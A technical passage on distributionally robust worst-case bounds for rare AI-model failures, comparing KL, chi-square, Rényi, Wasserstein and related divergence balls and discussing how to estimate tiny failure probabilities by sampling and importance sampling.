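| Radius ρ | Worst case q* | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.94 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.63 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.27 |
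| 0.01 | 0.0016 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.086 |

The square-root formula far underestimates the worst case in the lower rows. At ρ = 0.1, it gives 0.00045, about 1/27 of the true value.

### Starting from the tolerated failure rate

Hu and Hong concede that there may be no practical guidelines for choosing the radius. A developer can instead fix a tolerable worst-case rate and find the largest radius that keeps the worst case within it. That radius is kl evaluated at the tolerated rate. If the tolerated rate is one in a thousand, the radius is 0.0059 nats for p = 10⁻⁶, 0.013 for 10⁻⁹ and 0.020 for 10⁻¹². Each further tenfold reduction in p adds 0.001 × log(10), or 0.0023 nats.

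These radii are small. Suppose a harmless topic makes up 10% of the prompts in P. If its share rises to about 13.4% and nothing else changes, the new distribution is 0.0059 nats from P. If its share rises to about 26%, the distance is 0.1 nats. For p = 10⁻⁶, the worst-case catastrophe probability within a ball of radius 0.1 nats is 1.2%.

One can also fix the radius and the tolerated rate and ask how small p has to be. Hu and Hong solved this problem for engineers who choose a design subject to a chance constraint, such as "the probability of failure must be at most β". In the robust version, the constraint has to hold for every distribution in the KL ball. They show that this is equivalent to an ordinary chance constraint under P with a stricter level β̄ in place of β. The derivation starts from the dual. The worst case is at most β exactly when some θ makes ( ρ + log(1 − p + p × exp(θ))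 ) / θ at most β. Rearranging that inequality gives an upper limit on p, and writing t for exp(θ) − 1 and choosing the most generous t gives

β̄ = the maximum over t > 0 of ( exp(−ρ) × (t + 1)^β − 1 ) / t

Equivalently, β̄ is the base probability below β for which kl(β||β̄) = ρ. Once a one-dimensional search has found β̄, any method that can handle the ordinary constraint can also handle the robust one.

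The rescaled levels can be severe. Hu and Hong calculate that a 5% limit becomes 2.5% at a radius of 0.01, 0.27% at 0.1, and about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ at a radius of 1. They warn of "extreme conservativeness" when the radius is well above β. An approximation explains why. For small β and a radius at least as large as β, log(β/β̄) is roughly 1 + ρ/β, so the required base probability shrinks exponentially in ρ/β. With a tolerated rate of one in a thousand:

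| Radius ρ | Largest acceptable p |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.0059 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.01 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.020 | 10⁻¹² |
| 0.1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |

Nobody is going to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁴⁷, by sampling or otherwise. Aigner-Horev and colleagues raise a similar concern about learning. They suspect that under KL the number of examples a robust classifier needs may grow faster than any power of the required accuracy, and they leave the true rate as an open problem.

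In a related result, Hu and Hong show that the design with the lowest failure probability under P also has the lowest worst-case probability over the ball, at any radius. Once the radius is so large that even the best design has q* = 1, all designs tie. A developer comparing two candidate models on the same base distribution therefore learns nothing more from q* than from p.

### Does a robust bound need an accurate tail estimate?

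Aigner-Horev and colleagues state that the sensitivity of the map from p to q* determines how accurately one must estimate p. With KL, q* is sensitive to small absolute errors in p but much less sensitive to relative ones. At p = 10⁻⁶ and ρ = 0.1, the slope of q* as a function of p is about 1,270, so a tiny absolute error in p becomes a much larger one in q*. To get q* right to within 0.001, the developer has to place p between about 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. That requires an absolute precision of about one in a million, but it allows a relative error of about a factor of two either way, which is lenient for a rare-event estimate.

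So at a fixed radius well above p, KL bounds mostly don't require accurate tail estimates. They require only a nonzero estimate of the right order of magnitude, and even a crude upper limit on p gives a useful bound. If a developer runs 100,000 independent conversations and sees no failures, p is below 3 × 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence, which gives a worst case of 1.8% at a radius of 0.1. Learning that p was really 10⁻¹², seven orders of magnitude lower, would reduce the bound only to 0.47%, less than a fourfold improvement.

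With a million conversations a day, a base probability of 10⁻¹² means one expected failure every million days, but the 0.47% bound allows 4,700 failures a day. The bound is insensitive to p because the ball contains distributions that make the failing outcomes billions of times as likely, which also makes it weak evidence about whether the model is safe. Shrinking the ball makes an accurate estimate of p necessary again. To keep q* within ten times p when p = 10⁻⁶, the radius can be at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ nats, and the elasticity there is already 0.39. In a ball that small, the harmless topic's share can rise from 10% to only about 10.2%.

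Researchers who study heavy-tailed losses have found the same looseness. *What's in a ball?* (2015), which studies the distributions that different kinds of balls contain, finds KL divergence roughly "too liberal" because its balls can contain distributions with much heavier tails than the base. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) works out how fast the worst-case tail falls when the base tail follows a power law, meaning that the chance of a loss above x falls like x to the power −a. Under the Jeffrey divergence, a symmetrised version of KL with the same leading behaviour here, the worst-case chance falls only like ρ/(a × log x), which is the ratio ρ/log(1/p) again. With a = 2, a loss above a million is a million times less likely under P than a loss above a thousand, but its worst-case probability under KL at a radius of 0.1 is only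 2.5 times smaller.

More information about the shift can tighten the bound considerably. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2019) compares the KL bound, which controls only the average of the log likelihood ratio, with bounds that control every moment of it. Each alternative plotted in the paper is tighter than the KL bound for sufficiently rare events, although KL does better for ordinary ones. The tightest alternative assumes, among other things, that no outcome becomes more than e (about 2.7) times as likely. For p = 10⁻⁶, that assumption alone limits the new failure probability to 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, whereas a KL ball of radius 0.5, the value used in the paper's comparison, allows about 5%. To rely on the lower limit, the developer would need some reason beyond p itself to believe that no failing prompt will become more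 than 2.7 times as common.

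## How other divergences change the accuracy the bound needs

KL balls give loose bounds on rare events because making a rare event common increases the KL divergence so little. Other divergences increase more or less for the same change, and the size of the increase determines how accurately the developer must know p.

For any divergence of the form E_P[f(r)], the averaging argument of Aigner-Horev and colleagues again reduces the search to a single number q, the probability of A under Q. The worst case is the largest q for which

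p × f(q/p) + (1 − p) × f( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ) ≤ ρ

When p is tiny, the ratio q/p can be enormous, so the result depends mostly on how fast f grows.

### Chi-square, capped ratios and total variation

For the Pearson χ² (chi-square) divergence, f(t) = (t − 1)². The two terms add up to (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)), and solving for q gives

q* = p + √(ρp(1 − p))

until q* reaches 1. This looks like the small-radius approximation for KL, with ρ in place of 2ρ, but here it is exact. If the radius is well above p, the bound is close to √(ρp) and its elasticity is about 1/2, compared with 0.11 for KL at p = 10⁻⁶ and ρ = 0.1. A hundredfold error in p changes the bound tenfold.

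A cap on the likelihood ratio is simpler. If no outcome can become more than c times as likely, then

q* = min(1, cp)

and the elasticity is 1 until the bound saturates. Every error in p passes straight through.

Birrell and colleagues call a cap on the ratio an "untenable restriction in many cases". In the model they fitted to the failure times of 124 lithium-ion batteries, the probability density shrinks like a power of time near zero. They wanted to test a slower decrease, but that makes the earliest failures arbitrarily many times more likely, which no cap allows. A new jailbreak that almost nobody typed last month poses the same problem, although a cap is easier to defend if the developer first widens the base distribution to include such prompts.

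Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. With a radius of δ, the worst case is

q* = min(1, p + δ)

provided that failing outcomes are possible at all. The elasticity is p/(p + δ), which is close to zero for tiny p. A developer who allows a total variation of 0.01 gets a worst case of about 1% for any model that rarely fails.

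### Rényi divergence

The Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α(Q||P) = (1/(α − 1)) × log E_P[r^α]

For α above 1, Rényi divergences of larger order α give more weight to large likelihood ratios. Birrell and colleagues list the special cases. The divergence normally approaches KL as α falls to 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio as α grows without limit, so bounding it in that limit is the same as capping the ratio.

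Hölder's inequality gives a bound on the probability of A. Q(A) is the average under P of r over the outcomes in A, which is at most E_P[r^α]^(1/α) × p^((α−1)/α). If D_α(Q||P) is at most ρ, then

Q(A) ≤ exp( (α − 1)ρ/α ) × p^((α−1)/α)

The elasticity of this bound is (α − 1)/α, which is 1/2 at α = 2 and 0.9 at α = 10. Atar and colleagues derived the same inequality from a generalisation of the Gibbs formula with exponential averages on both sides and a Rényi divergence in place of KL.

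Their case against KL for rare events rests on how these quantities scale. Suppose a catastrophe requires six independent safeguards to fail, each with probability 0.1, so that p = 10⁻⁶. If a change of users raises each probability to 0.12, the true probability of catastrophe becomes 3.0 × 10⁻⁶. The total KL divergence is 0.0126 nats, which gives a KL bound of 0.0019. With twelve safeguards, p is 10⁻¹² and the true probability after the change is 8.9 × 10⁻¹², but the KL bound only falls to 0.0013. The Rényi bound of order 10 is 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ with six safeguards and 2.2 × 10⁻¹¹ with twelve.

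Adding safeguards increases the divergence and log(1/p) in the same proportion. The KL bound behaves roughly like their ratio, so the increases cancel. In the Rényi bound, p falls faster than the exponential of the radius grows, so their product shrinks with every safeguard. Atar and colleagues point out that their inequalities hold for any number of components and don't require the components to remain independent after the shift.

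The Rényi bound can still be poor if the order is badly chosen. Order 2 gives 0.0010 in the six-safeguard example, hardly better than KL. Even at a radius of zero, where the ball contains only P, the order-2 formula gives √p instead of p, whereas the two-outcome calculation gives the exact worst case for a single order. Birrell and colleagues therefore limit the divergence at a range of orders and use whichever order gives the lowest bound. The user specifies how quickly the probability of a large likelihood ratio must fall, such as by a power law, and their method constructs the set of distributions to match. This is less restrictive than a cap on the ratio, but the user still needs to know something about the tail of the shift.

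Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, study a smaller kind of change, where one parameter of P moves slightly. They bound the resulting percentage change in probability for every event whose probability is at least exp(−M). The bound is

the minimum over θ > 0 of ( M + log Z(θ) ) / θ

This is the KL dual with radius M and a different loss, the derivative of log P(x) with respect to the parameter. The formula is the same because the relative change in p is the average of that derivative over the failing outcomes, and the KL divergence of P conditioned on A from P is log(1/p).

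For example, suppose the parameter is the mean of a normal variable with variance 1, and A is the event that the variable exceeds a threshold chosen so that p = 10⁻⁶. The true sensitivity is 4.95, so raising the mean by 0.01 raises p by about 5%. The bound is 5.26. A standard alternative, the Cramér–Rao-type bound, uses only the variance of the derivative and gives 1,000. Dupuis and colleagues call this bound "rather useless" for rare events because it grows like 1/√p.

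### Failures that the base distribution never produces

The KL, χ², Rényi and capped-ratio bounds are all zero when p is zero. Reversing the arguments of KL avoids this. The reversed divergence, KL(P||Q), is the "likelihood" divergence among the earlier examples of f, under which Q can put probability on outcomes that P never produces. With a radius of r, the worst case solves

p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ) = r

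and if p = 0 this gives q* = 1 − exp(−r). A radius of 0.1 gives a worst case of 9.5% for a model that never fails under P.

Reversed KL describes statistical error well. Suppose P is a record of N independent conversations without a failure. If the true failure rate were 1 − exp(−r), the chance of such a record would be exp(−rN). For 100,000 conversations and r = 3 × 10⁻⁵, this chance is 5% and the worst-case failure rate is 3 × 10⁻⁵, the same as the 95% confidence limit in the earlier example.

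Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study balls of this kind centred on observed data. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, they prove that the chance of the worst case underestimating the true expected loss falls exponentially at rate r as N grows, and that no smaller closed, convex set gives the same guarantee. With infinitely many outcomes, they construct an example in which the bound for a decision chosen from the data is certain to be too low. To fix this, they let the observed distribution shift slightly, as measured by a second distance, before applying KL. These guarantees concern the distribution that produced the data, so a developer worried about next month's traffic also needs to allow for any change in traffic.

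### Moving outcomes instead of reweighting them

Wasserstein distance measures how far outcomes have to move to turn P into Q. It requires a distance between outcomes, which the divergences above don't use. In the order-2 version, the budget δ limits the root-mean-square distance moved. To make A as likely as possible, one moves the outcomes closest to A just far enough to enter it, continuing outwards until the budget runs out. The worst-case probability of A is therefore the base probability that an outcome lies within some distance u of A. The average squared distance to A, counting outcomes farther than u as zero, must equal δ², which determines u.

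The developer must now know the probability of near misses as well as p, and near misses may be rare too. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (Ahn, Chen and Zheng, 2026) gives an algorithm for estimating the near-miss probability when P is a multivariate normal distribution and A is convex. The algorithm draws the coordinate pointing towards A from an exponential distribution that starts at the edge of the enlarged event, draws the other coordinates as usual, and weights each draw by the likelihood ratio. It uses the same draws to find u and to estimate the probability.

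The estimator has provably vanishing relative error, so with a fixed, large number of draws, its percentage error shrinks towards zero as the event becomes rarer. Tests used a two-dimensional wedge-shaped event at different distances from the centre of the distribution, with δ = 0.001 and ten million draws. At a distance of 5, the relative error at the 95% confidence level was 20% for plain sampling, 0.07% for exponential tilting and 0.04% for this estimator. The estimator's variance was about 221,000 times lower than that of plain sampling, and it was about 25,000 times more efficient after accounting for its longer running time. On a portfolio of options with a worst-case loss probability of 4.4 × 10⁻⁶, the errors were 3.4% for plain sampling, 0.009% for exponential tilting and 0.007% for this estimator.

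The wedge also shows how loose a Wasserstein bound becomes for rare events. At a distance of 2, the base probability is 0.00135 and the worst case is 0.0024. At a distance of 5, the base probability is about 8.5 × 10⁻⁹ and the worst case is roughly 360 times higher, at 3.1 × 10⁻⁶. Ahn and colleagues prove that as the distance d grows, the worst case eventually falls no faster than δ²/d², because moving a probability of δ²/d² over a distance d uses the entire budget. At a distance of 5, the event itself makes up less than 0.3% of the enlarged event, so the bound is very sensitive to errors in the probability of near misses but hardly affected by errors in p.

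No comparable method exists yet for prompts. A developer would have to choose a distance between prompts, and there is little reason to expect the failing ones to form a convex set.

Shen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events*, found similar inflation in power system planning. In their example, a Wasserstein ball raises the probability of extreme demand from 1% to a worst case of 8.5%. When they replaced the Wasserstein distance with a weighted sum of 97% KL and 3% Wasserstein, the worst-case probability fell to 4.79%. The radii of the two sets are not directly comparable, so some of the improvement may come from the size of the new set.

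### Preventing tail inflation

*EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (Deo, 2025) works out how much each kind of ball inflates risk further into the tail. It studies measures such as conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst fraction β of cases, rather than the probability of a fixed event.

Suppose the chance of a loss above x falls like x⁻⁴. Then the average loss in the worst fraction β grows like β^(−1/4) as β shrinks, so it is about 3.2 times larger for the worst 0.01% than for the worst 1%. Over a χ² ball, the worst-case average grows like β^(−1/2), and the same change in β multiplies it by about 10. This matches the square-root formula for event probabilities, which turns a tail of x⁻⁴ into one of x⁻². An order-2 Wasserstein ball also gives β^(−1/2), and a KL ball makes the worst-case average infinite. For a normally distributed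 loss, the χ² ball inflates the average by a factor that approaches √2, while the factor for the Wasserstein ball grows without limit.

Deo's remedy combines a divergence that grows much faster than any power of the ratio with a base distribution that has the correct tail. One such divergence is f(t) = exp(t − 1) − t, under which the penalty for a tenfold ratio is about 8,100, compared with 81 under χ². He extrapolates the tail from a less extreme level where data are still plentiful. He proves that the worst-case average then grows at the same rate as the true average over a range of radii. For heavy tails, this holds on a logarithmic scale, so the two averages can still differ by a constant factor.

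He compared methods on a heavy-tailed loss at β = 1%, with a radius of 0.1. The remedy gave 1.1 times the true value, and a χ² ball around the same base distribution gave 1.9 times. A χ² ball around a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance gave only 0.3 times, so the ball didn't correct for the wrong tail.

In simulations with 500 data points, the remedy's bound was at least as high as the true value more than 95% of the time. When Deo mixed 10% lognormal losses into the heavy-tailed data, this rate dropped to 87–93%, compared with 60–70% for the bound from a Wasserstein ball around the raw data. He also divided Danish fire-insurance claims into 30 overlapping windows. In 26 of them, the remedy's bound was lower than the χ² bound but at least as high as the value for the full dataset.

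For a single event, the two-outcome equation shows what this faster-growing divergence does. When the radius is well above p but still moderate, the worst case is approximately

q* ≈ p × ( 1 + log(ρ/p) )

At ρ = 0.1 and p = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 12.5 times p, and its elasticity with respect to p is 0.92. This divergence removes most of the inflation, and the developer needs to estimate p with almost the same relative accuracy they want in the bound.

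### Tight bounds need accurate estimates

A radius of 0.1 in one divergence has no fixed relation to a radius of 0.1 in another, so comparing bounds at equal radii would be misleading. In the table, each set is just large enough to include the same shift, in which a harmless topic grows from 10% to 26% of prompts. The last column shows how far a developer would have to underestimate a true p of 10⁻⁶ to get half the correct bound.

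| Set | Radius or limit | Worst case, p = 10⁻⁶ | Worst case, p = 10⁻⁹ | Elasticity at p = 10⁻⁶ | Underestimate that halves the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped ratio | 2.6 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 2-fold |
| f(t) = exp(t − 1) − t | 0.25 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.93 | 2.1-fold |
| Rényi, order 4 (upper bound) | 0.54 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.75 | 2.5-fold |
| Pearson χ² | 0.28 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.50 | 4-fold |
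| KL | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.0070 | 0.11 | 9,000-fold |
| Reversed KL | 0.081 | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.0001 | none |
| Total variation | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.000006 | none |

These figures depend on the reference shift. Suppose each set is instead made just large enough to include a shift in which one topic grows from 0.1% to 1% of prompts. At p = 10⁻⁶, the KL worst case then falls to 0.0021 and the capped-ratio worst case rises to 10⁻⁵. The rows stay in the same order, but the gaps between them change.

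No choice of divergence can avoid the trade-off, because elasticity is the slope of the bound against p on log-log axes. If a bound stays within a fixed factor of p as p shrinks, its slope must average about 1, so an error in p typically changes the bound by about the same factor. A bound can be less sensitive to errors in p only if it falls more slowly than p does.

But sensitivity to p isn't a good reason to prefer KL. A developer who trusts an estimate of 10⁻⁶ only to within a factor of ten could use 10⁻⁵ to be safe. The capped-ratio bound would then be 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, still more than 400 times lower than the KL bound. Justifying the cap on the ratio is harder than allowing for error in p.

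## Estimating the dual from samples: plain sampling and importance sampling

The bounds so far take p, or the normaliser Z(θ), as given, but in practice the developer has to estimate it. The obvious way is to draw n outcomes from P, average exp(θL) over them, and use this average in place of Z(θ) in the dual. For a yes-or-no test, this means using the observed failure rate in place of p. Statisticians call the result a plug-in estimate.

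### The plug-in bound after 10,000 conversations

With p = 10⁻⁶ and a KL radius of 0.1, the true worst-case probability is 0.0119. The chance that a sample of 10,000 conversations contains no failures is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or about 99%, and the plug-in bound is then zero. Nearly all the other samples contain one failure, which gives an observed rate of 10⁻⁴ and a plug-in bound of 0.0226, about twice the true value. No sample of this size gives a bound close to the true value.

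The observed failure rate is correct on average, since 1% of 10⁻⁴ is 10⁻⁶. But the plug-in bound averages about 0.00022, roughly 50 times too low. A sample with one failure overstates p by a factor of 100 but the bound by only a factor of two, which is too little to offset the many samples with no failures, where the estimated bound is zero.

Most of the error comes from minimising over θ. If the developer knew the best tilt strength, 9.40, and kept θ fixed there, a sample with no failures would give 0.1/9.40 = 0.0106, which is only 11% too low, because the estimate of Z would be 1 instead of 1.012. But a failure contributes exp(θ) to the average, so the missing failures matter more as θ grows, and the minimisation pushes θ towards infinity, where the estimate of Z is worst. Fixing θ doesn't solve the problem, though, because the data don't contribute to the 0.0106. If p were 10⁻⁴, 37% of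 samples would contain no failures and would give the same 0.0106, less than half the correct 0.0226.

### Graded losses and downward bias

A graded loss gives the developer more information, but the plug-in bound still cannot exceed the largest loss in the sample. The sample average of exp(θL) is at most exp(θ × largest observed loss), so the dual expression is at most ρ/θ plus the largest observed loss. As θ grows, ρ/θ goes to zero.

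In the earlier three-outcome example, losses of 0, 0.5 and 1 have probabilities 0.989, 0.01 and 0.001. A sample of 1,000 contains no loss of 1 about 37% of the time. If ten of the sampled losses are 0.5 and the rest are 0, the plug-in bound at a radius of 0.05 is 0.0276, about a fifth below the true 0.0339. At a radius of 7 nats, the plug-in bound is 0.5, but the true worst case is 1.

The estimate is also biased low for a reason that doesn't depend on missing any particular outcome. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the log of a sample mean is on average lower than the log of the true mean. In large samples the shortfall in log Z(θ) is about V/(2n), where V is the variance of exp(θL) divided by Z(θ)². Minimising over θ lowers the bound further, because the minimum tends to fall where the estimated curve is too low. Liu and colleagues discuss this effect, known as the optimizer's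 curse.

Both biases make the model look safer than it is. Van Parys and Zwart (2025), in *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, observe that most research on estimating averages treats overestimates and underestimates as equally important, whereas people making decisions mostly worry about being too optimistic.

A larger radius doesn't solve the problem, because a KL ball of any radius around the sample contains only reweightings of the sampled outcomes. Van Parys and Zwart point out that if P is continuous, such a ball has zero probability of containing P. Prompts are discrete, but most of next month's conversations won't repeat last month's word for word, so in practice the ball excludes P here too.

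When the sample contains the outcomes that dominate Z, the plug-in method works well and takes almost no extra computation. *Financial Portfolio Risk Management* (Xu, 2013), a doctoral thesis, uses it to find how wrong a bank's risk figures could be if its model is wrong. The bank simulates its ordinary model once, multiplies the loss on each simulated path by the likelihood ratio exp(θL)/Z(θ), and reuses the same paths for every θ. The thesis applies this to portfolio variance, credit risk, hedging errors and the risk that a trading partner defaults.

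For the three-outcome loss, 10,000 samples give the bound of 0.0339 with a standard error of about 0.0019. But reweighting can't create failures that the sample lacks. Ahn and colleagues call the method robust Monte Carlo and credit it to Glasserman and Xu. They note that it isn't designed to reduce variance for rare events and that nobody has established how well it works for them.

### A sample-size rule that recommends one conversation

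*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives the best-known general answer to how many samples are enough. Estimating averages under a target distribution Q takes about exp(KL(Q||P)) draws from P. Here Q is the worst-case distribution, which is 0.1 nats from P, so the developer apparently needs exp(0.1) ≈ 1.1 draws, or about one conversation.

The rule assumes that the log weight, log(Q/P), usually stays close to its average under Q, which is the KL divergence. If it typically varies by s, then exp(KL + a multiple of s) draws are enough and exp(KL − a multiple of s) are too few. The rule is informative when s is small compared with the divergence, as it is in systems with many similar parts, such as the magnets physicists study. The developer's log weight is −0.012 for every safe outcome and 9.38 for every failure, so its standard deviation is about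 1, while its average is only 0.1.

The full theorem allows for this because it limits the average absolute error of the estimated failure probability under Q. For plain sampling, the limit includes a term equal to 2q\*, or 0.024, that disappears only once n exceeds about 130 million. A developer who reports zero is off by 0.012, which is well within the limit. Chatterjee and Diaconis recognise that absolute error is the wrong criterion for a rare event and prove a separate theorem for relative error. That theorem uses the divergence of P conditioned on A from the sampling distribution. Under plain sampling, this divergence is log(1/p), so the rule gives 1/p, or a million draws. The log weight is the same for every failure, so this time no fluctuations make the rule inaccurate.

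Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) show in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that, as p shrinks towards zero, the ratio of the plain estimate to p converges to 1 if and only if np, the expected number of failures, grows without bound. If p is one in a million, a million conversations give one expected failure, which is enough for a rough idea of p. For a standard error of 10% of p, the developer needs about 100 failures, or 100 million conversations.

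*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) uses χ² divergence instead of KL. For bounded functions, importance sampling is accurate once the number of draws is much larger than the average weight under the target, which is 1 + χ², or about 143 for the developer. But the accuracy is again absolute, not relative to the probability being estimated. With n plain draws, the weighted estimate of the failure probability under Q has a standard error of roughly √(142/n). At 10,000 draws that is 0.12, ten times the probability, and reducing it to a tenth of the probability takes 100 million draws.

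The sample itself usually shows no sign of the problem. If it contains no failures, every weight is the same and their sample variance is zero. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that judging convergence by the sample variance has this weakness in general. For any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the sample variance will very likely have met it, whatever the distributions are. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) includes a measure of effective sample size that compares the weights with equal ones, and it would give the full 10,000 here.

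Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest a different check, the expected share of the largest weight in the total, and give 0.01 as an example of a threshold. In the developer's problem, this share is 0.0001 in a sample with no failures and about 0.55 in a sample with one. The average is 0.0055, which is below the threshold, so the check passes. They warn that the check can pass wrongly in this way and give a similar example where the target puts about half its probability on one of N otherwise ordinary outcomes. The weights look fine while n is well below N, but the estimate converges only once n is well above N.

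### What samples alone can guarantee

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit on every sample-based method for lower-bounding KL(Q||P) that assumes nothing about the distributions. The bound is computed from complete knowledge of Q and N ≥ 2 draws from P, and must be correct with probability at least 1 − δ for every P and Q. For any P, the reported bound is then at most log N with probability at least 1 − 4δ.

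The proof replaces P with a mixture that draws from Q with probability 1/N and from P otherwise. The divergence of Q from this mixture is at most log N. With probability at least 1/4, N draws from the mixture include none from Q, and the sample then looks exactly like a sample from P. A method that often returned more than log N on samples from P would therefore be wrong too often on samples from the mixture.

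The Gibbs formula connects this to the dual. It implies that KL(Q||P) is at least θ × E_Q[L] − log Z(θ), so an upper confidence limit on Z(θ) gives a lower confidence limit on the divergence. If losses run from 0 to 1, applying the theorem to a Q whose loss is always 1 shows that an assumption-free upper limit on Z(θ) must be at least exp(θ)/N with probability at least 1 − 4δ, which is 80% for a 95% limit. Intuitively, a catastrophe with probability 1/N may well be missing from the sample, and it would contribute exp(θ)/N to Z(θ).

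The theorem applies only to guarantees that hold for every distribution, so it doesn't rule out good estimates of Z. McAllester and Stratos say stronger assumptions might avoid it, and estimators without guarantees can still be useful. They also found a mistake in an earlier paper, which claimed that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially. Its proof used the range of a function where it should have used the range of the function's exponential. At θ = 9.40, the developer's θL has a range of 9.4, while its exponential has a range of about 12,000.

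### A valid bound from a sample with no failures

For a yes-or-no test, the repair is easy. Instead of the observed failure rate, the developer puts an upper confidence limit for p into the bound. If n independent conversations contain no failures, the 95% limit is the p for which such a sample has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With no failures in n = 10,000 samples, the upper limit on p is 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ and the worst case at a radius of 0.1 is 0.028. Because q\* increases with p, the true worst case is below 0.028 whenever p is below its limit. The bound is therefore too low at most 5% of the time, provided the developer fixes n in advance and uses the corresponding limit when failures appear. After one failure, that limit is about 4.7/n and the bound is 0.031.

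If a sample of n draws contains no failures, no assumption-free method can give a 95% upper limit on p below about 3/n. Suppose a method reported 2/n. If p were really 2.5/n, about 8% of samples would contain no failures, and the reported limit would be too low for all of them. A 95% limit can be wrong for at most 5% of samples.

The table shows the effect of more testing, assuming no failures appear. The smaller radius keeps the worst case within ten times p when p = 10⁻⁶.

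| Conversations without a failure | 95% limit on p | Bound at ρ = 0.1 | Bound at ρ = 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻³ | 0.052 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.028 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.018 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.013 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| p known to be 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.012 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

At a radius of 0.1, 10,000 clean conversations give a bound of 0.028, and knowing p exactly would lower it only to 0.012, a factor of 2.4. A developer who chooses a ball that large has little reason to use a more elaborate estimation method. At the smaller radius, the same 10,000 conversations give a bound 40 times too high, and a better estimate of the tail would remove nearly all of the excess.

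The repair also extends to losses between 0 and 1. Because the exponential is convex, exp(θL) is at most 1 − L + L × exp(θ). Averaging gives Z(θ) ≤ 1 − μ + μ × exp(θ), where μ is the average loss under P. This is the yes-or-no formula with μ in place of p, so the developer can put an upper confidence limit for μ into the yes-or-no bound. The resulting bound is looser. In the three-outcome example, where μ is 0.006, it is 0.044 even when μ is known exactly, while the true value is 0.034.

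### The worst-case distribution as a proposal

To estimate p itself with fewer samples, the developer can use importance sampling with the dual's worst-case distribution as the proposal. For p = 10⁻⁶ and ρ = 0.1, a sample from this distribution is a failure with probability q\* = 1.19%, and each sampled failure has weight p/q\*.

The variance of one weighted draw, divided by p², is 1/q\* − 1, or about 83. Under plain sampling it is 1/p − 1, or about a million. To estimate p with a standard error of 10%, the developer needs 8,300 draws from the worst-case distribution or 100 million from P. For a standard error of 50%, which would change the KL bound by only about 5%, 330 draws from the worst-case distribution are enough.

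A more extreme proposal would do even better. If half the draws fail, as in the worst case at a radius of about 6.2 nats, 100 draws give a 10% error. If the proposal is P conditioned on A, every draw is a failure with weight p, so a single draw gives the exact answer. Beh and colleagues call this proposal the zero-variance distribution.

All of these proposals are circular. The weight p/q\* contains the unknown p, and the weight for a general tilted distribution, Z(θ) × exp(−θL), contains the unknown normaliser Z(θ). To draw failures from P conditioned on A, the developer must already be able to find them.

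The weights are the easier problem. Tilting by θ multiplies the odds of a failure by exp(θ). If the developer can draw from the distribution tilted by 9.40 and sees 1.19% failures, they can divide the observed odds by exp(9.40) to get p = 10⁻⁶ without knowing Z. More generally, dividing the weighted sum by the sum of the weights cancels the unknown constant, and Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that essentially the same sample-size rule applies to this estimator.

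Finding the failures is harder. The standard way to sample from a distribution known only up to a constant is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from one prompt, proposes a small change, and accepts or rejects it according to how probable the new prompt is compared with the old one. Under the tilted distribution, the sampler almost always accepts a change from a safe prompt to a failing one and rarely accepts the reverse. But a yes-or-no test gives every safe prompt the same score, even one that is one word away from a failing prompt, so the tilt has no effect until the sampler finds a failure. That search takes on the order of 1/p steps or more.

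### Reaching the failures in stages

Tilting by a smooth score instead of the yes-or-no result avoids this problem. The score S(x) should rise as the outcome x gets closer to failure. It might be the probability that a grading model assigns to the answer "yes, this is harmful". The event A stays the same, and the score only guides the sampling.

The developer then uses a sequence of tilt strengths, starting from θ₀ = 0, where the tilted distribution is P itself. Each distribution in the sequence makes high scores somewhat more common than the one before. The ratio of neighbouring normalisers is an ordinary average:

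Z(θ_{k+1}) / Z(θ_k) = the average of exp( (θ_{k+1} − θ_k) × S ) under the distribution tilted by θ_k

Since Z(0) = 1, multiplying the ratios gives the normaliser Z at the last tilt θ. Failures should be common at that tilt, and the developer can estimate p by averaging Z × exp(−θS) over the last batch of draws, counting safe draws as zero.

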